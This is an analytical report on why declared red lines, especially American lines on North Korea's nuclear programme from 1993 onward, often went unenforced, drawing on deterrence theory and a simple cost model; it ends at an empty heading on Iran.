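# Declared red lines that were not enforced, and what followed

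## What a red line is and how one can fail

In international politics, a red line is a limit that one state declares for another, saying or implying that it will punish a crossing, usually with military force. Often the rival crosses the line and the threatening state does not use force. American governments threatened North Korea over its nuclear weapons programme, but North Korea built the bomb anyway. In 2012 President Barack Obama warned Syria against using chemical weapons. Syria used them the next year, and the United States did not strike. Iran crossed a series of Israeli and American limits on its uranium for more than a decade before the bombing began in 2025. In each case the threatening state was much stronger and had the means to strike. Since 2025 some writers on AI policy have proposed similar threats against a rival's AI projects, so it matters why the earlier ones failed.

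"Line in the sand" is an old phrase, but "red line" took on its present meaning only in the 1970s, when American newspapers used it for how far Syria could go in Lebanon before Israel would react. The American Interest's *Why Red Lines Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* (2012) defines a red line as an act or situation that mandates a response. That definition is too strict for most real cases, since leaders nearly always leave themselves a choice about whether to respond. The article also notes that, besides deterring the rival, a red line helps the government that declares it judge whether a situation has become serious enough to act.

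### Stopping a rival and making it go back

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two uses of a threat. Deterrence keeps a rival from starting something. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, makes a rival stop or undo something it is already doing.

Schelling uses cars to illustrate the difference between deterrent and compellent threats. If I park across your road, my threat is passive, and you decide whether we collide. If I am already parked there and you want me to move, you have to drive at me so fast that only I can prevent the crash. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent threat needs a deadline. Often the punishment must already be under way and continue until the other side gives in, so the punisher must be able to bear it for that long. "Stop where you are" is also a simpler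 order than "go back", which leaves open how far.

When a rival crosses a red line, the state that declared it has to try to reverse what it failed to prevent, which is harder. A rival warned not to build a plant can comply by doing nothing. Once the plant is running, the state has to demand that the rival tear it down, by some date and to some agreed extent, and the rival has to believe that no further demand will follow.

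Credibility is how likely the target thinks the state is to carry out its threat. Resolve is a state's willingness to accept losses and risks over a given issue. A government may have a lot of resolve over its own cities and little over a civil war elsewhere. Reputation is what others expect a state to do, based on what it has done before.

### The two decisions

The target of a threat will cross the line if

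G > p × C

where G is what it gains by crossing, p is the chance it sees of punishment, and C is what the punishment would cost it. The threatening state will then strike if

S < H + B

where S is the cost of striking (lost aircraft, retaliation, a wider war), H is the harm the crossing does to it, and B is the cost of publicly backing down. The two are linked, because p is the target's guess about whether the second inequality holds.

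Suppose the target would gain 10 from crossing and lose 40 from punishment. Crossing is then worthwhile if the chance of punishment is below one in four. The threatening state would lose 30 by striking, and the crossing does it 12 of harm. If it would lose 10 by backing down, the harm and that loss total 22, which is less than 30, so it does not strike. If it would lose 20 by backing down, the total is 32, so it strikes. The target doesn't know which loss the state faces, but thinks there is an 80% chance that it is 10. The chance of punishment, p, is therefore 0.2 and the expected punishment is 8, so the target crosses. If those odds are right, four times in five the threat and crossing lead to no war and the target has made no mistake, while one time in five they lead to war.

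Small changes to the example can change the outcome. If the target crosses in four equal steps (salami tactics), each step does only 3 of harm, and the side that drew the line does better by not striking, even if it loses the full 20 by backing down. If the target instead raises its estimate of the chance of punishment to 0.3, its expected loss from crossing rises to 12, and it holds back. But if it also sees a 0.1 chance of being struck even if it doesn't cross, only the difference of 0.2 can deter it. The expected loss due to crossing is then 0.2 × 40, or 8 again, so it crosses. Schelling made the same point when he argued that "one more step and I shoot" works only if the other side also believes "and if you stop, I won't".

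A threat can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. A state will accept a strike that hurts it badly if not striking would hurt it more. Slantchev (2014) argues this in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, and the inequalities support it, since C, the target's pain, does not appear in the decision to strike.

H needs a qualification, because harm is a reason to strike only if the strike would undo it or keep it from recurring. Bombs can destroy a centrifuge hall, but they cannot revive people killed by gas, and they do little to erase what a country's engineers have learned.

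Scholars disagree about B. Schelling thought it was real: a state that drops one commitment discredits others that it would still like rivals to believe. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, the United States took no forceful action, and afterward had to argue that it had never lost anything that was rightfully its own. The political scientist Daryl Press, whom Jon Western cited on the blog Duck of Minerva during the Syrian dispute, found that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by the threatener's power and interests at that moment, and pay little attention to earlier bluffs. If so, B is small and a failed bluff does the threatener little harm. But a small B also makes the threat weaker, because the declaration then adds almost nothing to the threatener's reasons to strike.

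### Uranium, plutonium and breakout time

Most of the red lines relevant to this report concern nuclear programmes, and readers need a little physics to understand why governments drew them where they did.

A nuclear bomb needs a core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and about 0.7% uranium-235, a lighter isotope that can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually in gas centrifuges. Each centrifuge spins a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall, and a plant passes the slightly richer gas on through long chains of these machines. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, while weapons use about 90%.

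Those percentages are a misleading measure of how close uranium is to weapon-grade. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach 5%, the plant must remove about 860 of the other atoms, leaving 7 in 140. Reaching 20% means removing another 105, reaching 60% another 23, and reaching 90% only 4 more. This count ignores the uranium-235 that real plants lose in their waste, but the result is similar when measured in separative work, the unit engineers use for enrichment effort. Uranium at 60% has had roughly 99% of the work needed to make it weapon-grade. The same centrifuges do all of the enrichment, so a country with a large fuel plant and a stock of reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment for a bomb, whether or not it intends to build one.

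Plutonium forms in reactors when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons, and reprocessing chemically separates it from the spent fuel. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) cites a conservative estimate of the material needed for a first weapon, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. The estimate comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. Specialists call this amount a "significant quantity".

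Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb. In *A Redline for Iran?* (December 2021), Brewer and Miller put Iran's at probably as little as a month. They thought Iran would then need another year or two to make a warhead that a missile could carry. Levite and Dalton explain that the measure is popular because fissile material is the bottleneck that outsiders can most easily see and count. They add that the figure depends heavily on the scenario. A state that tried to "sneak out" by working in secret would presumably take longer, but nobody could rigorously estimate how much longer.

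A red line on nuclear weapons has two obvious places. A weapon threshold forbids building or possessing a bomb, while a capability threshold forbids the ability to build one, such as having enough material for one bomb. The choice depends partly on a guess about how the state will behave. In an abstract on the Rising Powers Initiative site, Jacques Hymans and Matthew Gratias argue that the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, who wanted a capability threshold for Iran, was treating a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium as practically a bomb. Obama's weapon threshold rested on the assumption that Iran would test a device before relying on an arsenal. Hymans and Gratias side with Obama because they think Iran was very unlikely to build up untested bombs in secret as Israel had done.

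### Four weaknesses in a line

A rival can get past a red line by finding a way around it instead of forcing the other side to back down. The political scientist Dan Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, explains this with a gunman who wants a rich man's wallet. The gunman can shoot him and take it (brute force), demand it at gunpoint (coercion), or grab it and bet that the victim won't attack to get it back (a fait accompli). A fait accompli is a limited gain, taken without permission, in the hope that the other side will relent rather than escalate.

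The doctoral thesis behind this work, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015), argues that such grabs are most likely where a line is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable. Altman later applied the theory to nuclear programmes with Nicholas Miller, cited above for the breakout estimate.

A red line is arbitrary when nothing distinguishes it from the points on either side, as with a limit of twenty-five kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The target knows it is hard to imagine a cabinet going to war over the twenty-sixth kilogram after tolerating the twenty-fourth.

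A red line is imprecise if nobody can say exactly which acts cross it. Even "no nuclear weapon" is imprecise, because there is no widely accepted definition of a nuclear weapon. In the early 1990s Pakistan reportedly kept its fissile cores, warheads and delivery vehicles apart, but by Levite and Dalton's account it could have put a bomb together in hours or days. Whether it had a nuclear weapon depends on the definition.

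A red line can be clear but incomplete, forbidding one route to an outcome while leaving another open. In 1977 American and Soviet intelligence found South Africa preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and both governments pressed it not to test. South Africa did not test, but it secretly built a handful of bombs. Tandler (2012), in *The Thin Red Line*, saw the same gap in a red line for Iran that forbade only uranium enrichment above 90%, because it would seem to allow Iran to design and test a weapon.

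An unverifiable line forbids something that the declaring state cannot reliably detect. Noronha (2024), in *Blocking the Breakout*, a paper for the advocacy institute JINSA, cites reports that Iran was doing computer modelling relevant to a weapon. Satellites cannot photograph such work, and the IAEA's mandate covers nuclear material and related activities but gives it no general remit over warhead design. A state can also wrongly conclude that a line has been crossed. In October 2002 American intelligence wrongly judged that Iraq had banned weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and that judgment helped to justify a war.

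The statistical evidence for the theory concerns territory. Altman collected every land grab since 1918 and found that two-thirds of them targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. Only one of the 36 island seizures, that of the Falklands, led to war. But grey areas are also where states already have competing claims, so some of this pattern would appear even if weak lines did not encourage land grabs. The figures may also not apply to nuclear programmes, which grow over years and partly out of sight, whereas an island is seized in a day and in full view. Support for the theory on nuclear lines comes from case histories like the ones above.

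Those histories suggest that every nuclear line has at least one of the four faults. Lebovic (2016) reviews the main candidates in *Red Lines and Green Lights*. A nuclear test is an attractive line because it is hard to miss and hard to explain away. But a state could hide and disperse enough material for several bombs before testing, leaving an attacker with far more targets. A line at one bomb's worth of material comes earlier, but some non-nuclear states own large stocks without alarming anyone, and a growing number of centrifuges making low-enriched uranium may be just as dangerous in the long run. Hawks therefore want the line at early signs of bad faith, such as breaking treaty obligations, which risks attacking a country over an ambiguous signal.

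The simplest red line is no enrichment at all. FDD's *Any Iranian Enrichment Gives Tehran a Path to Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a brief from an advocacy institute, argues for this line, and zero is about the least arbitrary limit possible. But governments disagree about whether a state may enrich at all. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, but its text does not specify whether that right covers enrichment or reprocessing, as the Arms Control Association's *Zero Enrichment* notes. Against a country that already enriches, the demand is also compellence from the first day. H, as defined above, is small too, because a few kilograms of reactor fuel do little immediate harm. The target therefore has reason to doubt that anyone will go to war over them.

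### Should a line be vague?

Governments mostly leave grey areas in their red lines, even though rivals can exploit them. Lebovic gives two reasons. A target that knows exactly where the line is can "snuggle up to the line" and gain everything short of it. A government that has been exact may also end up fighting over an incident it would otherwise have let pass, mainly to protect its credibility. But a vague line can also put credibility at stake. Obama's 2012 warning to Syria left open how much gas would count, how certain the evidence had to be and what the response would be, and critics still charged him with wrecking American credibility.

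Schelling thought some vagueness was unavoidable, since no one can define a commitment in every detail and no one starts a war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered over a border. But vagueness invites probing. A rival can trespass a little, claim it was an accident if it meets resistance, and carry on if it doesn't. Schelling's partial remedy was a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable, which makes the loopholes look less safe. That may work for a state that can withstand a few overreactions, but it is dangerous when the overreaction is an air war.

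A red line can be vague about the forbidden act or about the punishment, and much of the argument about red lines fails to separate the two. A government can close loopholes by saying precisely what it forbids, and still be free to choose its response if it doesn't say what it will do. President Eisenhower did something close to the reverse over Quemoy, a small island near the Chinese coast held by the government on Taiwan (then Formosa). Whether the United States would defend the island depended on whether it judged an attack there to be the start of an assault on Taiwan itself, so China had to guess what was forbidden.

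The American Interest took the view in 2012 that moving a red line is worse than leaving it vague, arguing that constantly shifting the lines on Iran was corroding the credibility of the governments that drew them. Even a clear and steady line is only a statement until someone acts on it, and Altman and Powers (2022) note in *When Redlines Fail* that an adversary can simply ignore one. They still don't recommend giving up red lines.

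### What can follow a crossing

Enforcement means carrying out the threatened response after the rival crosses the line. If the threatener doesn't do so promptly, it may make no response, which here means nothing beyond protest. More often it makes a substitute response, replacing the threatened measure with another, such as sanctions, sabotage or a negotiated deal. A substitute can be effective. In 1945 French troops occupied a corner of northern Italy and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman cut off the supplies on which the French army completely depended, and the French withdrew without a fight.

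Enforcement is late when a government uses the threatened force months or years after its red line is crossed. For most of that time, nobody, including the target, can distinguish late enforcement from no response, so a government that sees its rival do nothing in the first year may wrongly conclude that the rival won't act in the fifth.

A state may also use force when no one has crossed a declared line. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor in Syria that it had never publicly warned Syria about. Such attacks provide little evidence about whether declared threats are credible, and counting them as enforcement would overstate how often states enforce their red lines.

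The 2025 attacks on Iran can fit under two of these headings, depending on whose red line is applied. In 2012 Netanyahu set Israel's line at enough medium-enriched uranium for one bomb. Iran later accumulated several bombs' worth of uranium enriched to a much higher level, so by that standard the attacks were late enforcement. Obama's line forbade only a weapon, which Iran had not built, so by his standard the attacks were force without a crossing.

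## North Korea: from threats to prevent a bomb to living with one, 1993 to 2026

North Korea's bomb programme began at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, with a small reactor and a plant that could extract plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel. North Korea had joined the NPT, so it had to give the IAEA an honest account of its nuclear material. In early 1993 the agency doubted that account and asked for a "special inspection", a power it had never used. North Korea refused, and in March it gave the three months' notice the treaty requires for withdrawal (International Peace Institute, 2010). In June, just before the notice ran out, it suspended the withdrawal after talks with the United States.

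American officials had already debated using force under President George H. W. Bush. They suspected that North Korea was negotiating in bad faith, but even the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, rejected a military solution. This account comes from declassified papers that the National Security Archive (2017), a research group at George Washington University, put online.

President Bill Clinton drew the first clear public line on 7 November 1993, when he said in a television interview that North Korea "cannot be allowed to develop a nuclear bomb". Asked about a pre-emptive strike like Israel's on an Iraqi reactor, he would not discuss options, according to the official transcript, the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Interview With Timothy Russert and Tom Brokaw on "Meet the Press"* (1993). He left the consequences of crossing the line unspecified.

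North Korea may have crossed this line before Clinton drew it. It had extracted some plutonium in 1989, perhaps enough for one or two bombs, and nobody outside the country knew where it was. Colin Powell, secretary of state under the next president, said in an interview that North Korea probably had a bomb when Clinton spoke (Scoop, *Powell IV NBC's Meet the Press with Tim Russert*, 2002).

### The strike that Perry set aside

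In May 1994 North Korea began to unload the fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon, which held about six bombs' worth of plutonium. The US defence secretary, William Perry, ordered a plan for an airstrike on the site. Ashton Carter, one of his assistant secretaries, later told the Senate in *Three Crises with North Korea* (2003) that the Pentagon was very confident in the plan. It expected precision bombs to destroy the reactor and bury the plutonium without releasing a radioactive plume, which would set North Korea's nuclear programme back many years.

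The Pentagon was also confident of winning the war that might follow, but the fighting would take place in the crowded suburbs of Seoul, the South Korean capital, within range of North Korean artillery. It estimated that 52,000 American troops would be killed or wounded in the first three months, and that the South Korean military would suffer 490,000 casualties. These figures, which iNFOnews, a Canadian news site, repeated in 2017 from Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*, exclude civilians and North Koreans. In April 1994 South Korea's defence minister, Rhee Byong Tae, told Perry that another war would leave his country "totally wiped out", according to a cable later released by the National Security Archive (2014).

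Perry set the plan aside and the administration turned to sanctions. On 5 June Clinton said in an interview, published in the Public Papers of the Presidents as *Interview With Wolf Blitzer of CNN* (1994), that he was taking a sanctions resolution to the UN Security Council. He also asked himself whether the situation was serious at that moment and answered "Perhaps not." The danger was a bomb that North Korea might later build and use or sell. A president would have had to weigh that possibility against half a million military casualties.

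North Korea replied that it would treat sanctions as an act of war and would turn Seoul into a sea of flames. Its officers also told American officials that they would not wait, as Iraq had in 1990, while the United States gathered an army: "We will not give you time to collect troops around Korea to attack us" (National Security Archive, 2013). This warning created a dilemma for Perry, who wanted to send reinforcements before any sanctions. More troops would mean far fewer casualties if war came, but sending them might start a war.

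Perry was briefing Clinton on three options for reinforcement when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from North Korea. Its ruler, Kim Il Sung, had told Carter he would stop the work at Yongbyon in exchange for a light-water reactor, a type less suited to making bombs. Perry tells the story in Frontline's *William Perry*, a 2003 interview for American public television.

Accounts differ on how explicit the American threat had been. Clinton recalled in December 2002 that "we told them we would attack unless they ended their nuclear program". Perry told Frontline that the government was willing to risk a war but not to initiate one, and that he never rejected the strike plan, only postponed it until he had tried everything else. The 1994 cable supports Perry, as it records him telling Rhee, "We will not initiate war". Clinton, speaking eight years later, probably remembered the threat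 as firmer than it was. North Korea could still see American preparations, and its own warnings suggest that it took the possibility of an attack seriously.

### What the freeze covered

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor and related plants within a month, let the IAEA monitor the freeze, and stay in the NPT. The United States agreed to organise a consortium to supply light-water reactors totalling about 2,000 megawatts, with a target date of 2003. Until the first reactor was running, North Korea would receive heavy oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year. The text, which the IAEA circulated as *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), put the hardest steps last. North Korea did not have to account fully for its past plutonium until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, or finish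 dismantling Yongbyon until the new reactors were finished.

The freeze held at Yongbyon for eight years. Ashton Carter estimated in 2003 that North Korea would otherwise have had about fifty bombs' worth of plutonium by then, and that the six bombs' worth in the unloaded rods had stayed there. But the deal was incomplete, one of the weaknesses described earlier. It left the 1989 plutonium where it was and set up no regular checks on other sites. North Korea respected the freeze on plutonium while working on uranium elsewhere.

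Both sides were slow to carry out the agreement. Many members of Congress hated it, and Perry says the administration had no prospect of winning their approval for a peace agreement or diplomatic relations. He paid for the first year's oil, about $10 million to $15 million, from an emergency defence fund. North Korea later said that American failures had forced it to hedge, but Perry thought it had been getting a good deal.

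### "Will not tolerate", 2002 and 2003

In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with evidence of a secret programme to enrich uranium. According to Powell, the North Koreans first denied the programme and then admitted it. The United States stopped the oil shipments. On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it would restart Yongbyon, and on 21 December it cut most of the agency's seals on the reactor and interfered with its cameras (IAEA, 2002). It then ordered the inspectors out, and they were due to fly home on 31 December. North Korea left the NPT in January 2003. Voice of America's *Nuclear Weapons in North Korea* (2003) dates the reactor's restart to 27 February.

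The urgent problem was the fuel from 1994. Ashton Carter and Perry warned in a joint article that North Korea could move the plutonium anywhere once it had extracted it. By early February, according to news reports, trucks were carrying the rods away from Yongbyon. Carter told the Senate that inspectors could not examine the rods in their new locations and an airstrike could not bury them there. North Korea reprocessed the fuel that year. Perry had drawn up his 1994 plan with this act in mind, but this time the United States did not come close to a strike.

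President George W. Bush's government hardly threatened an attack. Its national security strategy of September 2002 spoke of acting pre-emptively against threats, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Preempting preemptive action* noted how far its officials now went to assure everyone that North Korea was safe from attack. Powell said on 29 December that no pre-emptive strike was planned. He added that North Korea had had a couple of nuclear weapons for many years, and "if they have a few more ...". Two days later Bush told reporters that "this is not a military showdown; this is a diplomatic showdown" (White House, *President Discusses Iraq and North Korea with Reporters*, 2002).

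The firm language came afterwards, on 14 May 2003, when Bush and the new South Korean president, Roh Moo-hyun, declared that they "will not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea". Bush repeated the phrase on 23 May beside the Japanese prime minister, Junichiro Koizumi. But the White House's *Joint Statement* (2003) also committed both leaders to eliminating the programme "through peaceful means", and said only that increased threats "would require consideration of further steps".

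This was compellence, since by Powell's estimate the weapons already existed, but it came with no deadline and no punishment already under way. It is hard to count it as a military threat, and historians who list it as a red line that Bush failed to enforce are a little unfair to him. The words were strong enough for others to quote back, but a North Korean official who read the whole text would have found little to fear in it.

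### The test and the move to a transfer line

In the summer of 2006, Ashton Carter and Perry, both out of office, called on Bush to destroy a long-range missile on its pad before North Korea could test it (Business Insider, *Obama's Secretary Of Defense Nominee Wanted To Bomb North Korea In 2006*). Bush let the launch go ahead. On 9 October, North Korea tested a nuclear device.

Bush called the test unacceptable the same day, but he drew a new red line at the transfer of nuclear weapons or material. He warned that if North Korea transferred either to another state or to terrorists, the United States would consider that a "grave threat" and hold North Korea "fully accountable". Powell had already discussed a similar line in December 2002, when an interviewer said that the United States could not let North Korea sell or ship nuclear bombs. Powell agreed that this "would be a red line that would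 definitely be crossed".

A red line against transfer has advantages. It again aims to deter an act, whereas a demand to give up a tested bomb would require North Korea to reverse a decade of work in public. The harm is also greater and more immediate if the buyer is a terrorist group. But a sale is hard to detect. At a Harvard panel in September 2003, Ashton Carter held up the speakers' water pitcher to show how little material a bomb needs, and called it "a fantasy" to think that anyone could seal off North Korea tightly enough, The Harvard Crimson reported. Powell had also been vague about enforcement. American and Spanish forces had recently stopped a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen, then let it go because Yemen was a legitimate buyer. When the interviewer asked whether the United States would stop a nuclear shipment, Powell conceded that his answer was "a bit of a fuzzy"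 one.

### The reactor in Syria

A test of the new line came within a year. In 2007 Israel showed the Bush administration evidence that Syria was building a reactor in its eastern desert. Israel bombed the reactor that September. American officials later said publicly that North Korea had helped build it and that it resembled the one at Yongbyon.

Bush did not strike the reactor himself. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Syria, Iran, and American Credibility*, by a participant in the administration's discussions, gives the wording of the intelligence as one reason. The analysts could think of no purpose for the reactor except a weapons programme, but they officially expressed "low confidence" that it was part of one because they had found no work on a warhead. They had been badly wrong about Iraq, which the participant thinks made them timid.

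North Korea, the supplier, faced no military punishment. IAEA inspectors had returned to Yongbyon in 2007 to monitor a new freeze agreed in talks among six countries, and those talks continued after the bombing. In October 2008 the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

Bush's warning covered nuclear "weapons or material", and a reactor design with engineers to build it is arguably neither. Much of the help must also have come before the warning in October 2006, since a reactor takes years to build. A lawyer for the administration could therefore have argued that North Korea had crossed no declared line. But the line was meant to stop North Korea from spreading the means to make bombs, and a reactor that produces plutonium year after year is a bigger contribution than a few kilograms of the metal. The gap in the warning also suited Washington, because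 nobody there wanted to punish North Korea during a negotiation. No government has publicly shown that North Korea ever sold a finished weapon. The warning may have deterred such a sale, or North Korea may never have wanted to part with a weapon.

### "It won't happen", 2017

North Korea asked the inspectors to leave in 2009 and tested a second device. It tested a third in 2013 and two more in 2016. The Security Council tightened its sanctions over the same years. By the end of 2016, North Korea had crossed the red line against possessing a bomb a decade earlier, and attention had moved to the range of its missiles.

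In his 2017 New Year speech, North Korean ruler Kim Jong Un said that preparations to test an intercontinental missile were almost complete. Donald Trump, then president-elect, wrote on Twitter on 2 January that North Korea claimed to be close to a nuclear weapon able to reach parts of the United States, and added, "It won't happen!" The tweet could be read as a threat or a forecast. In August he removed some of the doubt by promising "fire and fury" if North Korea kept threatening the United States.

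North Korea tested two intercontinental missiles in July 2017, its most powerful nuclear device in September and a longer-range missile at the end of November. iNFOnews reported that the November missile had a likely range of more than 8,000 miles, enough to reach any part of the American mainland. The following week, the United States and South Korea held air exercises with more than 200 aircraft. North Korea's foreign ministry said the only remaining question was when war would break out, but Trump did not order a strike.

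The line was imprecise, so he never had to admit that North Korea had crossed it. A missile that flies far enough in a test may still fail to deliver a warhead, which has to survive the heat of re-entry and explode on target. In December 2017 reporters could still write that North Korea was "almost" able to threaten the mainland with a nuclear strike.

Perry said in December 2017 that the US government had taken the position in 1994 that it would not permit a North Korean bomb. "We have said that many times since then," he said, "but then we really meant it."

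### Summits, and an arsenal that stayed

Trump met Kim in Singapore in June 2018 and in Hanoi in February 2019. At the time of the second meeting, the National Security Archive noted that the Singapore agreement had proved difficult to carry out. The two sides disagreed about what "denuclearization" meant and about the order of steps. North Korea wanted sanctions relief and normal relations first, while the United States wanted verifiable dismantlement first. The Agreed Framework had handled the question of order by putting the hard steps at the end. In Hanoi the two leaders could not agree on the order, and they left without a deal.

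In September 2022 North Korea passed a law declaring its nuclear status irreversible, and in 2023 it put its nuclear policy into the constitution. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads and enough fissile material for up to 40 more. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump called Kim "a nuclear power". His National Security Strategy of December 2025 did not mention North Korea. The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy of January 2026 described North Korea as a nuclear danger to the United States itself and gave South Korea the main responsibility for deterring it. Neither document repeated the old demand that North Korea disarm.

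### Why a strike kept getting harder to order

In the second inequality in the opening section, S < H + B, S is the loss from striking, H is the harm that a strike can undo, and B is the loss from backing down. Over these 25 years the total harm from North Korea's programme grew, because a missile that can hit Los Angeles is worse than spent fuel in a storage pond. But a strike could undo less and less of that harm, and S rose.

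Most of S is the chance that North Korea answers a strike with war, multiplied by the harm that war would do. Suppose the chance is 60% throughout, and that a war in 1994 would have done 100 units of harm, so that S was 60. A strike would have removed nearly the whole programme, a benefit of 45, and avoided the 10 units of harm from backing down. The total, 55, was slightly less than S. By mid-2003 a war would have done the same harm, but the plutonium had left Yongbyon, so a strike would have undone only 20 units of harm. In 2017 a strike could have removed some missiles and plants, a benefit of 50 because the stakes were now so high, and Trump's public promises had raised the harm from backing down to 20. But war could now mean nuclear explosions over Seoul or Tokyo. If such a war would have done 400 units of harm, S was 240, compared with a total of 70 in favour of striking.

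| Year | S | H (only what a strike could undo) | B | H + B | A strike pays only if the chance of war is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 60 | 45 | 10 | 55 | 55% |
| 2003 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 30% |
| 2017 | 240 | 50 | 20 | 70 | 17.5% |

These numbers are invented, and the record supports only the direction in which they change. The last column shows how much more optimistic each president would have needed to be to order a strike. In 1994 Clinton could have ordered one if he had put the chance that North Korea would fight back at slightly under 50%. By 2017 Trump would have needed to be more than 80% sure that it would not retaliate.

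The record supports the fall in H between 1994 and 2003. "In those days, we knew where the plutonium was," Ashton Carter told the Harvard panel. "Today, we don't know where it is." He still thought a strike on the fuel rods and the reprocessing plant could delay the programme by years, and said so in other Senate testimony, but by September he called the military option "a lot less available than it was in 1994". Moving and hiding material costs less than building air defences, and other states have also made their programmes harder to hit. Iran, for example, put an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow.

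Perry is also a source for the later rise in S. In April 2017, shortly after American missiles hit a Syrian airbase, he called that operation relatively cost-free and said that Korea would be nothing like it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t go to war* (2017), he predicted "with high confidence" that North Korea would answer an airstrike with a conventional attack on the South. He expected that it would then start to lose, and that leaders who saw their regime falling might use nuclear weapons as a last act. That December he said that an all-out nuclear war in Korea could cause casualties approaching those of the First World War or even the Second. Magsamen (2018) gave the Senate a similar list of reasons why several administrations had held back. She thought even a limited strike would probably escalate quickly, with artillery fire on Seoul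 and possibly a nuclear or chemical attack.

The 60% is the weakest number in the table, and people who favour a strike usually dispute it. They argue that North Korea's rulers want above all to survive, and would absorb a limited attack because a war would finish them. Ashton Carter made part of this argument in 2003, when he pointed out that an invasion of the South would mean the end of the regime. Perry starts from the same premise, that the regime is evil and reckless but not crazy, and still expects it to hit back. Much depends on whether North Korea could tell a single raid from the start of an invasion, and its officers said in 1994 that they would not wait to find out. Nobody has tested this, and given the 2017 estimates of a war's toll, a president would need to be very sure of the answer before ordering a strike.

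The growing danger of using force can't explain the first decision, however. In 1994 North Korea had at most a bomb or two, which it had never tested, and the United States still held back because of North Korea's conventional firepower close to Seoul. Christopher Ford, a former American official for non-proliferation, makes a similar point in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* to rebut North Korea's claim that it needed the bomb. He argues that its conventional forces and its chemical and biological threats to Seoul had already deterred an invasion for decades. If he is right, North Korea was already protected when it built its bomb, and each later stage added to that protection. A state without such protection would be far more exposed while its programme is still small and easy to find.

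### Iraq, Seoul and Beijing

Another popular explanation for American restraint in 2003 is that Bush was busy preparing to invade Iraq. The timing fits, and Powell played down North Korea, which was months from more bombs, while he pressed the case against Iraq, which was perhaps years from having one. He denied that the administration was preoccupied, and said that Iraq was different because it had defied the UN for twelve years and had used weapons of mass destruction against its own people and its neighbours. Iraq probably explains why Bush made so little of the North Korean crisis, and why he didn't even bluff. But the United States also held back in 1994 and 2017, when it was not preparing to invade Iraq, so the war can't be the main reason.

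South Korean opposition is a better explanation because it lasted. Rhee thought war unthinkable in 1994. Roh had urged the United States against both sanctions and force before he took office, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *S. Korean president, Bush express hopes for N. Korea*. In January 2003 his country's diplomats were suggesting a letter in which Bush would promise not to attack, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2003*. An American president would find it very hard to start a war from the territory of an ally that objects to it. Still, South Korea objected because the shells would land on South Koreans, so this explanation is largely the same as the artillery threat.

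China had more influence on the sanctions than on the decision not to strike. Powell said in 2002 that it supplied 80% of North Korea's energy and 40% of its goods, so no embargo could work without it. Ashton Carter thought that China could strangle the regime but would not, because it would then have 22 million refugees on its border. Ford, more harshly, argues that China and Russia don't mind proliferation that mainly troubles the United States and its allies. He points out that China kept the Security Council from acting on North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT for three years, until the 2006 test. Ford served in the first Trump administration and takes a dark view of Beijing generally, but the three-year delay is a matter of record. Because of the delay, North Korea faced little punishment for its most important step, the reprocessing of 2003, until after it had a working device.

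### Did the threats achieve anything?

Perry credits the freeze to the policy of 1994, which he calls "coercive diplomacy", meaning talks backed by a credible threat of force. Kim Il Sung made his offer as sanctions and reinforcements were on their way, which supports Perry's view. But Kim was also asking for reactors, and the promised project grew so large that South Korea alone expected to contribute around $3 billion. Because North Korea faced a threat and was also offered a reward, nobody can say how much each mattered. The same is true of 1999, when Perry and Ashton Carter went to Pyongyang and offered a choice between better relations and a path on which the allies would use "all means of pressure, including those that risked war". North Korea kept the freeze and agreed to stop testing long-range missiles for a time.

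The eight-year freeze was the best result of these years, and it came in the only period when the American government seems to have been ready to fight. The vaguer and safer threats of later years achieved much less. The sanctions imposed for North Korea's tests may have slowed it, but it went from a first nuclear test in 2006 to an intercontinental missile in 2017 while the sanctions were getting tougher. Perry thought the fear of an American attack raised by the 2017 threats had made North Korea take the United States seriously and had worried China enough that it might at last join in real pressure, but no disarmament followed.

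Threats can also make the target want the bomb more. For a government that fears invasion, most of the gain from crossing the red line (G in the first inequality) is protection, and every hint of attack increases that gain. According to The Harvard Crimson, Ashton Carter thought in September 2003 that the invasion of Iraq had probably convinced officials in North Korea and Iran that Saddam Hussein fell because he had stopped short of getting a bomb, and that he would have been safer if he had kept going.

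## Israeli and American lines on Iran's uranium, 2003 to 2015

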